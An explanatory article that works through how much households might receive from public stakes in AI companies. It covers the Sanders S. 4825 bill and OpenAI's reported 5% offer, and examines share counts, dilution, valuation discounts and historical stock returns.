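# What public stakes in AI companies could pay households

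## The proposals and the basic sum

A public stake in an AI company is a block of its shares that a government or government-owned fund holds for residents. During 2026, a US senator, the president and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each proposed a version of this idea. Several versions would pay residents money from the shares, and the largest promise so far is a little over $1,000 per person per year. Such promises rest on one short multiplication, which readers can repeat once they know a few terms.

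### Shares, dividends and funds

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who holds 5% of a company's shares owns 5% of its value, usually has 5% of the votes at shareholder meetings, and receives 5% of any dividends. Dividends are cash payments that a company can choose to make to its shareholders from its profits. Young, fast-growing companies mostly keep their cash and spend it on growth, so their owners make money only by selling shares for more than they paid.

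A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests in financial assets and may pay out part of their value or return. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes its basic job as holding and investing government savings for the current and future needs of citizens. The best-known American example is the $91 billion Alaska Permanent Fund, which has saved the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976. Since 1982 it has sent residents a yearly payment, set at $1,200 for 2026.

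Alaska also calls that payment a dividend, which causes confusion because a company's dividend goes to its owners, while Alaska's goes from a fund to the public. A fund can pay the public without receiving any company dividends if it sells some of its assets. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, reported that one plan's $1,000 cheques would come from an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies, but the 5% in that plan is a share of the fund's market value, and the companies might pay no dividend at all. A clearer name for that share is the payout rate, the percentage of its value that a fund pays out each year, whether the money comes from dividends or from selling assets.

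A profits tax brings in cash in any year when companies make taxable profits, and the government need not own anything. A stake, by contrast, gains or loses value with the share price and produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the holder sells. Some critics prefer the simpler tax, including the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, who says in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), "JUST. TAX. THEM." A government can also combine the two by levying a tax that companies must pay in stock. The Financial Express traces that design to two law professors, one of whom, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, says their version would not give the government a controlling stake.

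A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, and either a tax or a public stake could fund it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort such schemes by how much control citizens get over the assets that produce the income. With a basic income alone, citizens influence companies only through the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund adds a shareholder's vote, which the state casts, and a claim on dividends that survives if the company moves abroad. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and receive whatever those shares pay, while households with a claim on a fund receive whatever the legislature decides to distribute.

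### The proposals

In October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which contains nine groups of policy ideas. The seventh is national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, one of the measures for an economy with dramatic job losses. Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. It was similarly cautious in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* included "sovereign wealth models" as one possible response to unprecedented unemployment. At around 5% unemployment, it would go no further than widening existing investment accounts so that they could hold stakes in AI companies. Neither text includes a size for the public stake or a payout rate. Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend", but according to The Financial Express, taxes on the AI sector would pay for it, so it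 would not be a return on a public stake.

OpenAI went further in its policy paper of 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reported that the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets, covering AI companies and the broader economy. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The size of the stake was still a guess two months later, when Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, cited industry estimates that each company would donate between 1% and 5% of its equity.

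President Trump had already told reporters in early June that "pieces could be given to the American public", without naming a percentage. His officials disagreed about the form this should take. Munis, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. According to Morales (2026), in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance preferred "pre-distribution", meaning that people receive assets early on, over giving away cash. Under that approach, a family's account balance might grow without the family ever receiving a yearly payment.

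The most detailed plan is S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, AI data centres, the computing hardware behind them or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held 50% of the total. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company later issued more shares, to raise money or to pay staff, it would owe the government a matching number. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote the shares.

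Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would allow annual payments to households but not guarantee them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's press release, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and says a 5% annual dividend "could provide" more than $1,000 to everyone in America. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary with the same title as the bill, states that the fund will distribute the 5%. Under the bill itself, however, 5% of the fund's average market value over the year, less running costs, is only "authorized to be appropriated". Congress would still have to pass a spending law before any money left the fund, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. No distribution could require the sale of shares.

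On 2 July, two weeks after the bill, The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a voluntary counter-offer, in which OpenAI proposed donating 5% of itself to a public vehicle. The $42.6 billion figure is based on the company's $852 billion valuation in a March funding round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted other leading US developers to give up similar stakes. The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, and none had commented publicly. Semafor had earlier described Altman's model as a cross between the Alaska fund and Trump Accounts. Neither The Next Web nor Axios reported a payout rate. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a way to create a shared benefit.

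No household can count on these payments yet. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress dated 28 August, describes S. 4825 as still a proposal, one whose constitutionality companies might challenge, and notes that the White House had released no details of its own talks as of July. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, recorded no action on the bill after the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Sanders had no co-sponsors at the launch. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. A voluntary deal would probably need Congress too. According to Axios, the government acquired its 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act,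 but a deal with the AI developers would likely need a new one.

### The basic sum

Every promise of a yearly payment from a public stake comes down to the same formula:

**payment per person = company value × public share × payout rate ÷ population**

All the sums here use a round US population of 340 million. Sanders's press release doesn't give a population figure, but a payment of "more than $1,000" out of $350 billion implies fewer than 350 million recipients, which is consistent with 340 million. A difference of ten million people would change the Sanders payment by only about $30.

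Under that plan, the fund owns half of the companies and is worth $7 trillion, which implies the companies are worth $14 trillion. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. This calculation doesn't test whether $7 trillion is a sound value for the fund.

Estimating the payout under Altman's reported terms requires a guess about which companies would join. Suppose the leading AI companies are together worth about $16 trillion, somewhat more than the Sanders figure implies, and each hands over 5%. The public stake is then $800 billion. All the calculations that follow use this example, though nobody has proposed it in exactly this form. The $16 trillion has to include listed giants such as Google's parent company, because OpenAI's $852 billion is only a little over 5% of it. If the fund pays out 5% of its holdings each year, the rate in S. 4825,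 it pays $40 billion a year, or about $118 per person.

If OpenAI alone took part, the stake would be $42.6 billion and the payment about $6.

| Case | Company value | Public share | Public stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825, at its sponsor's valuation | $14 trillion | 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| Running example | $16 trillion | 5% | $800 billion | $40 billion | about $118 |
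| OpenAI alone | $852 billion | 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |

Almost all of the gap between the top two rows comes from the public share, which is ten times larger under the Sanders bill. The payment is proportional to each of the first three numbers in the formula, so doubling any one of them doubles the payment. At a 5% payout rate, each $1 trillion of public stake pays about $147 per person per year.

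### What the sum takes for granted

The multiplication is sound, and the only doubt is about the numbers that go into it. Each stake value in the table is the public's percentage multiplied by the company's value at its latest share price or funding round, before any adjustment. Nolan noted in June that a donated stake in OpenAI would have no agreed market price until the company listed on a stock exchange. The sum therefore needs a better estimate of what the public would actually own, and how much of it would remain after companies issued more shares to other people.

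Supporters expect the payments to rise. Sanders's office says a fund could eventually help provide health care, education and housing for everyone, if the companies grow as fast as many analysts expect. The Congressional Research Service observed in August that US share valuations were already historically high, and that past investment booms around new technologies often ended in sharp corrections. How fast AI shares could plausibly grow from here can be judged partly by arithmetic and partly by what sovereign wealth funds have earned and paid over decades, and how governments have fared when they held a few companies instead of a broad portfolio. Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government bought in, but that is a single case during a boom in chip stocks.

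Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, says one question the government must settle is how it would earn income from its AI shares. In June 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if that continued, he replied, "We will see what happens", and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That addresses the worry about losses but leaves open where $350 billion a year would come from, especially under a bill that does not allow distributions to force a sale.

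Even a fund that already has cash must choose a payout rate it can sustain through bad years, and 5% may or may not be low enough. That rate has to be settled before asking whether the payments could be large enough to matter to a household, and what happened to earlier schemes that promised families an income from company shares. The last question, for Congress, is how much of a payment that moves with the stock market it can count on in a yearly budget.

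## Working out what the public would own

The headline value of a 5% stake is the number of shares in it multiplied by the latest share price. Both numbers need checking. Private companies get their price from a funding round, and listed companies get theirs from the stock market. Anthropic went from private to listed in November 2026, so its figures illustrate both methods.

### From a funding round to a market price

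In a funding round, a private company sells a small block of new shares to investors, and its valuation is the price per share multiplied by all of its shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a price of $589.01 per share for the largest part of the round, in which investors bought 70 million shares, or about 4% of the company. The valuation applies that price to all of Anthropic's shares.

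These investors also hold a liquidation preference, which means they get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or someone buys it cheaply. An ordinary share was therefore worth slightly less than $589.01, though the gap would become large only if the company collapsed. A fund that received ordinary shares in OpenAI should likewise expect them to be worth a little less than its $852 billion valuation implies.

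A flotation, or initial public offering, lists a company's shares on a stock exchange, where trading changes their price throughout the day. Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 1.10 billion new shares to the public, earlier investors sold 24 million, and seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, bought another 313 million privately.

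The total number of shares is harder to determine, because it depends on whether promised shares are counted. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates it from the final prospectus, the legal document for investors. After the flotation there were 13.37 billion shares, including the 147 million extra that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic has also promised shares to staff, who hold options and stock awards, and to Amazon, which holds notes, a form of loan, that convert into shares at about $3.37 each. With all the promised shares, Cape Fear Advisors' total is 18.14 billion, and adding the banks' extra shares makes it about 18.28 billion. "5% of Anthropic" could therefore mean 668 million shares or 914 million.

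| Date (2026) | Share price | 5% of 13.37 billion shares | 5% of 18.28 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $55 billion | $76 billion |
| 19 November, first close | about $97 | $65 billion | $89 billion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $49 billion | $68 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $71 billion | $97 billion |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | $114.44 | $76 billion | $105 billion |

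The first close is from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and the next two prices are from *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026). The last price is from TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a Chinese report on that morning's trading, when the shares were down 5.45% from the previous close.

Press reports don't always use the same share count. Headlines that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price used the larger count. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* gave a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which implies 13.2 billion shares. The same page listed only 7.58 billion "shares outstanding", which at $96 a share would give a market value of about $730 billion.

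The safest method for a fund is to multiply the number of shares it would receive by the market price. Investors can read about Amazon's notes and the staff awards in the prospectus, so the price should already reflect them. An agreement that promised 5% would have to specify which share count it was based on, because the difference was worth $28 billion on 4 December.

### Why a large block is worth less

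A market price is the price of the last few shares traded. A block of 668 million Anthropic shares equals 59% of what the public bought in the flotation, and few buyers could take that many without asking for a lower price. They would also want compensation for the risk of holding a stock whose price rose by more than half between its low in late November and the morning of 4 December.

Buyers sometimes pay extra for a large block of shares because it lets them direct the company, but a public stake in Anthropic would give little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the board. Business partners mostly hold nonvoting stock. If the government received 5% of the company's value in that stock,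 it would have no votes.

Seven business partners paid the full $83 a share for $26 billion of stock, 2.37% of the company, which is some evidence against a steep discount. But they had commercial reasons to buy. The chipmaker AMD, for example, was meeting part of a commitment it had made in a hardware supply agreement. A government fund would need buyers who wanted the shares only as an investment.

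The right discount is a matter of judgement. A 10% discount, used here for illustration, reduces the value in the running example from $800 billion to $720 billion and the yearly payment from $118 to $106. A fund that never sold its shares could ignore the discount, but it could pay out only the dividends it received from the companies.

### New shares or existing ones

There are two ways to hand the public a percentage of a company. Existing owners can give up some of their shares, which leaves the total unchanged, or the company can issue new ones. New shares increase the total, so the company has to issue more than the percentage suggests. If *N* shares exist and the company issues *n* more to the public, the public's fraction is

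**f = n ÷ (N + n), so n = N × f ÷ (1 − f)**

To give the public a 5% stake, a company would have to issue new shares equal to 5.26% of its existing ones. For a 50% stake, it would have to issue as many new shares as already exist. If it issued new shares equal to half of the existing ones, the public would own 50 of every 150 shares, or a third.

That mistake is easy to make with S. 4825, the Sanders bill. Under the full U.S. Senate text, the Treasury "shall hold 50 percent of all outstanding equity interests" immediately after the payment, and every share it receives must be new. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100. The shorter U.S. Senate summary, however, describes the tax as 50% of all outstanding equity. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, describes it the same way and notes that payment cannot come from existing stock. Read together,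 those descriptions suggest that the company would issue only 50 new shares, which would give the public a third of the company. On that reading, the fund would be worth about $4.7 trillion, and the payment would be $686 a person instead of $1,030.

Two other clauses protect the public's 50% stake. The calculation ignores buybacks, so a company could not reduce the number of shares it owes by buying back its own stock first. The penalty for underpaying starts from a 60% holding, which by the same formula requires 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

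The public's stake also has to be valued at the share price after the new shares are issued. Issuing them doesn't make the company worth more, so each share is worth less. Multiplying the new shares by the old price would value a 5% stake at 5.26% of the company, a slight overstatement, but it would value a 50% stake at 100% of the company.

### Auditing the $7 trillion

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published its $7 trillion estimate "at current valuations" without listing the companies or giving a method. Checking the estimate means looking for the $14 trillion of AI business it implies.

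The best-known developers aren't worth nearly enough. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. At their June valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, was seeking $1.75 trillion, according to a Reuters figure in the news story *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Even counting all of SpaceX, the total is about $3.6 trillion. Half of that would pay about $262 a person at a 5% payout rate.

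The other $10.4 trillion would have to come mainly from listed companies. The Congressional Research Service names eight with significant AI activities: Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Micron. Together they make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If the whole index is worth roughly $60 trillion, the eight are worth at least $24 trillion. For the Sanders estimate to hold, about 43% of that value would have to come from their AI business.

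The $7 trillion is possible because the bill's definition of AI business covers data centres and hardware as well as any model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Nvidia would be liable for most of its business, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google for a large part of their cloud computing. Apple, which mainly sells phones, would contribute much less. Roughly three quarters of the $7 trillion would come from companies other than the three that Sanders named.

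Most of those businesses have no separate market price. Alphabet's share price, for example, reflects the combined value of search, advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and AI models. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would require such companies to split off their AI business within 90 days. The new company could not do any non-AI business or share directors with the old one, and no owner with other lines of business could hold it. Until the new company had a market price, the Treasury would value it at least once a year, using the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method.

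Appraisers could differ widely on the value of a company's AI arm. If a parent company is worth $3 trillion and its AI arm brings in a quarter of its revenue, one appraiser might give the arm a quarter of the value, or $750 billion. Another might note that investors pay about twice as much per dollar of revenue for fast-growing AI companies and arrive at $1.5 trillion. The public's half would then be worth $375 billion or $750 billion, and the yearly payment from that company would be $55 or $110 a person.

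Some of the difference would depend on contracts not yet written. For example, an AI model that improves Google's search results earns money through advertising, which would stay with the old company. The new, half-public AI company would have to charge the old one for using the model. The lower the charge, the more value would stay with the existing owners, who would therefore have reason to prefer a low one.

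The audit must also avoid counting the same shares twice. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%. At the price on the morning of 4 December, those holdings were worth about $425 billion. That amount is part of Anthropic's market value and also part of Alphabet's and Amazon's, so an estimate of AI business can include it only once. The running example doesn't need this correction, because a fund with 5% of each of the three whole companies would own some of Anthropic directly and a little more through the other two.

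### How a stake shrinks

After the transfer, the companies will keep issuing shares to raise money and pay staff. If new shares issued to others make up 3% of the company each year, a 5% stake falls to 5% × 0.97^10, or about 3.7%, after ten years.

A smaller percentage is not always a loss. When investors pay a fair price for new shares, the company receives cash equal to the value of those shares, so the public's holding is worth the same as before. Existing owners do lose value when a company issues shares below the market price, as in Amazon's conversion at $3.37. Stock awards to staff also cost them, although the company gets work in return. The more common mistake is to assume the percentage stays constant as the company's value grows. If the $16 trillion group doubled in value over those ten years, the stake would be worth about $1.2 trillion, not the $1.6 trillion that a constant 5%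 would give.

Anthropic's figures show the size of this gap. Between May and the flotation, its headline value rose 57%, from $965 billion to about $1.52 trillion using the larger share count. The number of shares rose from about 1.6 billion to 18.3 billion, which is consistent with a ten-for-one split plus the new issues. Adjusted for such a split, the May share price was $58.90, so a shareholder gained 41%.

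The new shares from the flotation and the private sale made up 10.6% of the 13.37 billion shares outstanding afterwards. They would have reduced a fund's 5% stake to about 4.5%. With the May funding round included, the stake would have fallen from 5% to roughly 4.2% in six months, as much dilution as six years at 3% a year.

Anthropic may issue more shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash in hand before the flotation. Revenue and borrowing could cover much of the rest, but selling new shares is an obvious way to cover any shortfall.

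Private companies need not publish their share counts, so outsiders can't easily calculate how fast OpenAI's is growing. For large listed companies, anyone can calculate this rate by comparing the share counts in successive quarterly reports. Large, profitable companies often buy back about as many shares as they give to staff, so 3% a year would be high for them. An estimate for a mixed group should use a separate rate for each company.

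The matching-share rule in S. 4825 would keep the public's stake at 50%, but it would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company is worth $200 and the fund owns half. An investor puts in $10 for new shares, and the company is now worth $210. The fund's half rises to $105, although the fund paid nothing. The investor's shares are worth $10, so the other private owners' shares fall from $100 to $95.

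The fund would effectively receive half of all the money companies raised by issuing shares. Anthropic received $117.6 billion for the new shares it issued in November, and under this rule about $59 billion would have passed from its private owners to the public. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, or to pay staff in cash. That could leave them with more debt, which would make the public's shares riskier.

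### Who pays, and what happens to the price

Giving the public shares in a company transfers wealth from its existing owners. If founders donate shares they already own, only their stakes shrink. If the company issues new shares, all existing owners give up the same percentage of their stakes, including staff, venture capital funds, foreign investors and anyone whose pension is in an index fund.

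If S&P 500 companies supplied the whole $800 billion of the running example, the index would lose about 1.3% of its value, again using $60 trillion for the total. A saver with $100,000 in an index fund would lose about $1,300, but an equal share of the public stake would be worth about $2,350. Only people with more than roughly $175,000 in such a fund would lose more than they gained. Under S. 4825, losing half of $10.4 trillion of listed AI business would cost the $100,000 account about $8,700, against an equal share of about $20,600 in the public fund. Americans as a group would come out ahead because foreign shareholders would bear part of the cost and receive nothing, though the Treasury would lose some of the tax it now collects on company shares.

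The comparison makes the scheme look better than it is in one respect, because a saver can sell an index fund at any time but nobody could sell their equal share of a fund that Congress controls.

As the largest shareholder in every one of these companies, the fund would lose money when their value fell, although Sanders's office says that the companies would bear any losses and the federal government would not. A 30% fall would take $2.1 trillion from a $7 trillion fund and reduce the payment by 30%.

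The transfer could also lower the value of the companies themselves, in addition to diluting their shares. Under S. 4825, the fund's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicted with the financial interests of the other owners. Investors would probably pay less for shares on those terms. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, expected the bill to push AI companies offshore. The drafters anticipated this, and a company that left would generally still owe the tax if it kept the same majority owners or its main management in the United States. It would be harder to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

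Nobody knows how much value would be lost. A 20% loss would cut the $14 trillion to $11.2 trillion and the payment from about $1,030 to about $820. Some of the loss would come before the transfer, because investors would start selling as soon as the bill looked likely to pass. A voluntary gift of 5% should reduce the value much less, since it wouldn't change who controls the companies, but share prices might still fall if investors thought the government would seek more later.

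## Estimating how fast AI shares could grow

A public fund that has settled what it owns still has to guess what its shares will be worth in ten years. Supporters usually point to how fast the companies are growing. Fortune put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $25 billion in early 2026 and Anthropic's at about $47 billion in May. Buyers have already seen these figures, so the growth explains why the shares are expensive but doesn't show that they will rise further.

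### Growth is already in the price

A shareholder's return comes from three places:

**yearly return ≈ dividend yield + growth in profit per share + change in the price-to-earnings ratio**

The price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. At a ratio of 20, investors pay $20 for every $1 of yearly profit. They pay more when they expect profits to grow, and the ratio usually falls once growth slows.

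Suppose a company pays no dividend, its profit per share grows 15% a year for ten years, and investors initially pay 60 times that profit for a share. After ten years, profit per share is about four times as large, but growth has slowed and investors pay only 20 times profit. The share price has risen only 35%, or about 3% a year. A company whose profit per share grows 3% a year, whose annual dividend is 4% of its share price, and whose share price stays at the same multiple of profit earns its owners about 7% a year.

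Railways made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, according to the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). Yet since 1900 railway shares have returned more than the market as a whole, and more than the newer technologies that competed with them, probably because investors expected the decline and paid low prices.

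For AI shares to earn a high return, the companies have to grow faster than today's buyers expect. Nobody can observe that expectation directly, but analysts can work out how much profit would justify the price.

### The profits that today's prices require

US shares have returned 6.6% a year after inflation since 1900, according to the same yearbook, and that is the ordinary return used here. At that rate, $1 grows to about $1.90 in ten years.

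Anthropic was worth $2.09 trillion at its share price on the morning of 4 December, counting all the shares it has promised to staff and to Amazon. To give shareholders an ordinary return without paying dividends, it would have to be worth $3.96 trillion in ten years, in today's money. If investors then valued it at 20 times its annual profit, that profit would have to be $198 billion. The same calculation for OpenAI starts from the $852 billion valuation in its March funding round.

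| Company | Value now | Value needed in ten years | Profit needed at 15 times | At 20 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.09 trillion | $3.96 trillion | $264 billion | $198 billion | $132 billion |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $1.61 trillion | $108 billion | $81 billion | $54 billion |

The companies' present revenues are much smaller than these profits. Evalueserve's *Anthropic and the Mega-IPO March Set to Rewire Capital Flows* estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year before the flotation. At a 25% profit margin, the company would need about $790 billion of revenue to earn $198 billion. Reaching that in a decade would take twelvefold growth, or 28% a year above inflation. OpenAI would need about thirteen times its early 2026 revenue.

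The growth could come early. Evalueserve, a consultancy, calculated that a price near $2 trillion would require Anthropic to reach $190–200 billion in revenue by 2028. After that, revenue growth of about 19% a year for eight more years would be enough.

Dilution of 3% a year would raise the profit needed at a valuation of 20 times earnings from $198 billion to about $269 billion, though any cash from selling the new shares could help the company earn it. Investors may also want more than an ordinary return from a company this risky. If they want 10% a year after inflation, the profit needed is $271 billion, even without dilution.

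### What newly listed shares have returned

Anthropic listed in November and SpaceX in June, and OpenAI has been preparing to follow. *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, covers 9,181 companies that listed in the US between 1980 and 2023. An investor who bought each one at the end of its first trading day and held it for three years earned 19.4% on average, compared with 39.6% for the market over the same periods.

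Most of that shortfall comes from small companies. The 835 companies that already had at least $1 billion in yearly sales, in 2024 dollars, trailed the market by only 1.8 percentage points. Technology companies with more than $100 million in sales beat it by 13.7 points, and even the unprofitable ones did well. But those technology figures leave out 1999 and 2000, the peak of the internet boom. Companies that listed in those two years lost 53% on average over three years, while the market lost about 21%.

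Returns also varied widely around these averages. Among 3,876 larger companies that listed between 1975 and 2020, 48% had lost money for their shareholders after five years, and 28.5% had lost more than half of their shareholders' money. About one in eight had more than tripled it.

A company's price matters as well as its size. In Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), Ritter says that companies that list at more than 40 times their yearly sales generally disappoint. They trailed the market by 15.4% over three years, while those below 40 beat it. At its first close, Anthropic's shares outstanding were worth about 20 times its annual revenue rate. But Ritter uses sales over the previous twelve months, which are much lower than the current rate for a company growing this quickly. By his measure, Anthropic was above 40 if its sales in those twelve months were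 less than about $32 billion.

The technology market as a whole looked cheaper in 2025 than in the internet boom. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) gives the median price at the first close as 43 times sales in 1999, 49.5 times in 2000 and 13.7 times in 2025. Companies listing in 1999 and 2000 typically had about $12 million in sales. Ritter's top group includes every company with sales of $1 billion or more, so its average is only a loose guide for a company with about $65 billion in sales.

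### What the largest companies have returned

Most of the $16 trillion in the running example is in companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which are already among the largest in the world, rather than in newly listed ones. Companies at that stage have historically performed worse than their fame suggests.

*Think Twice About Chasing the Biggest Stocks* (2026), by the fund manager Dimensional, covers every company that joined the ten largest in the US between 1927 and 2025. In the three years before joining, these companies' shares beat the S&P 500 by an average of 27.2% a year. They roughly matched it over the next three years, and trailed it by 1.6–1.7% a year over five and ten years. Dimensional sells diversified funds, and the sample is only 50 to 58 companies, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously. Companies mostly reach the top ten because their share prices have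 risen a great deal, and investors who buy then pay the higher price after missing the gains. A public fund that received its shares in 2026 would be in the same position.

Holders of a single company face worse odds. *Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions* (Petajisto, 2023) covers roughly the 3,000 largest US shares from 1926 to 2022. Over ten years, the median share trailed the market by 7.9%. Among shares with returns in the top fifth over the previous five years, the median trailed by 17.8%. The average was better than the median because a few shares rose enormously. In the 1990s, for example, Cisco and Dell each beat the market by almost 20,000%.

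In 1979 Emory University received a large gift of Coca-Cola stock, and by 2000 that stock made up more than half of its endowment of about $5 billion. The holding had by then lost around 30% of its 1998 peak value, about $1 billion, while the market had risen about 30%. Emory's chief operating officer said the university still had more than a diversified portfolio would have given it. Over the next five years the shares fell a further 25% behind the market, and Emory cut them to a tenth of the endowment. It could have sold much earlier, because it paid no tax on sales and had no need to control Coca-Cola. A government fund would also pay no tax on sales, but a bill like S. 4825, under which no distribution can force a sale, might make it slower to diversify.

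### A few companies produce most of the gains

Most US shares have been poor investments, and a small number of companies have produced much of the market's gain. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers all 29,754 US common shares from 1926 to 2025. The median share lost 6.9% over its life. Together the companies made their owners $91 trillion more than short-term government debt would have paid, and 46 of the 29,081 companies produced half of that. Nearly 60% of companies left their owners worse off than the government debt would have. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports the same pattern in Bessembinder's earlier work on 64,000 shares worldwide, where the top 2.4% of companies produced all of the net gain between 1991 and 2020.

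Recent gains are even more concentrated. Thirteen companies accounted for half of the $48 trillion in gains from 2017 to 2025, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 9% of the total. Supporters of a public stake can fairly say that someone who avoided shares in giant technology companies in 2016, on the grounds that large companies tend to lag, would have missed most of the decade's gains.

A public stake in today's leading AI companies may miss the next group of winners. The Economist column *How to share the AI windfall* (2026) points out that a government buying stakes has to guess which companies will benefit most from AI, while a tax on profits reaches whichever ones do. An index fund also avoids the guess, because a company's weight in the fund rises with its value. A fund with a fixed list of donor companies would miss one founded in 2028 unless the law kept adding new donors. The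 $200 million receipts threshold in S. 4825 would add them, but Sam Altman's voluntary offer, as reported, would not.

Owning ten AI companies instead of one spreads the risk less than it appears to, because they buy from and invest in each other. Prospect gives the example of Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which OpenAI committed to spend on Nvidia's chips. If customers spent less on AI, Nvidia, OpenAI and the cloud providers that sell OpenAI computing power would all suffer.

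### Booms, and the claim that index funds always rise

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how a technology can succeed while its shares do badly. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only the people who had invested in it, and they can limit that risk by holding many other investments, so they will pay high prices for its shares. As the rest of the economy adopts the technology, everyone's income comes to depend on how well it does, and holding other investments no longer removes the risk. Investors then demand a higher return, so prices fall even though the technology is spreading. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern in American railway shares before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000. In their account, investors can recognise the rise and fall only afterwards, so nobody could have profited by predicting it.

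Competition is another reason. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. At that share, Anthropic would have to create about $9 trillion of value a year to earn $198 billion in profit. Anyone who buys at today's price is counting on Anthropic to create value on that scale or to keep a far larger share than innovators usually have.

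Index funds tied to the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones have each failed to rise over at least one period of five to ten years. Advocates often answer that shares recover if the owner waits. In The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America’s Future?*, Steven Hill, a former policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, incorrectly writes that these funds "have always risen" over any period of that length.

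The S&P 500 fell 24% between the end of 1999 and the end of 2009, from 1,469 to 1,115. With dividends included, the loss was about 9%, or nearly 30% after inflation. The Dow fell about 9% over the same ten years, before dividends. The Nasdaq Composite, which holds many technology companies, peaked at 5,049 in March 2000 and had fallen 78% by October 2002. Ten years after the peak it was still down by more than half, and it did not pass its old high until April 2015.

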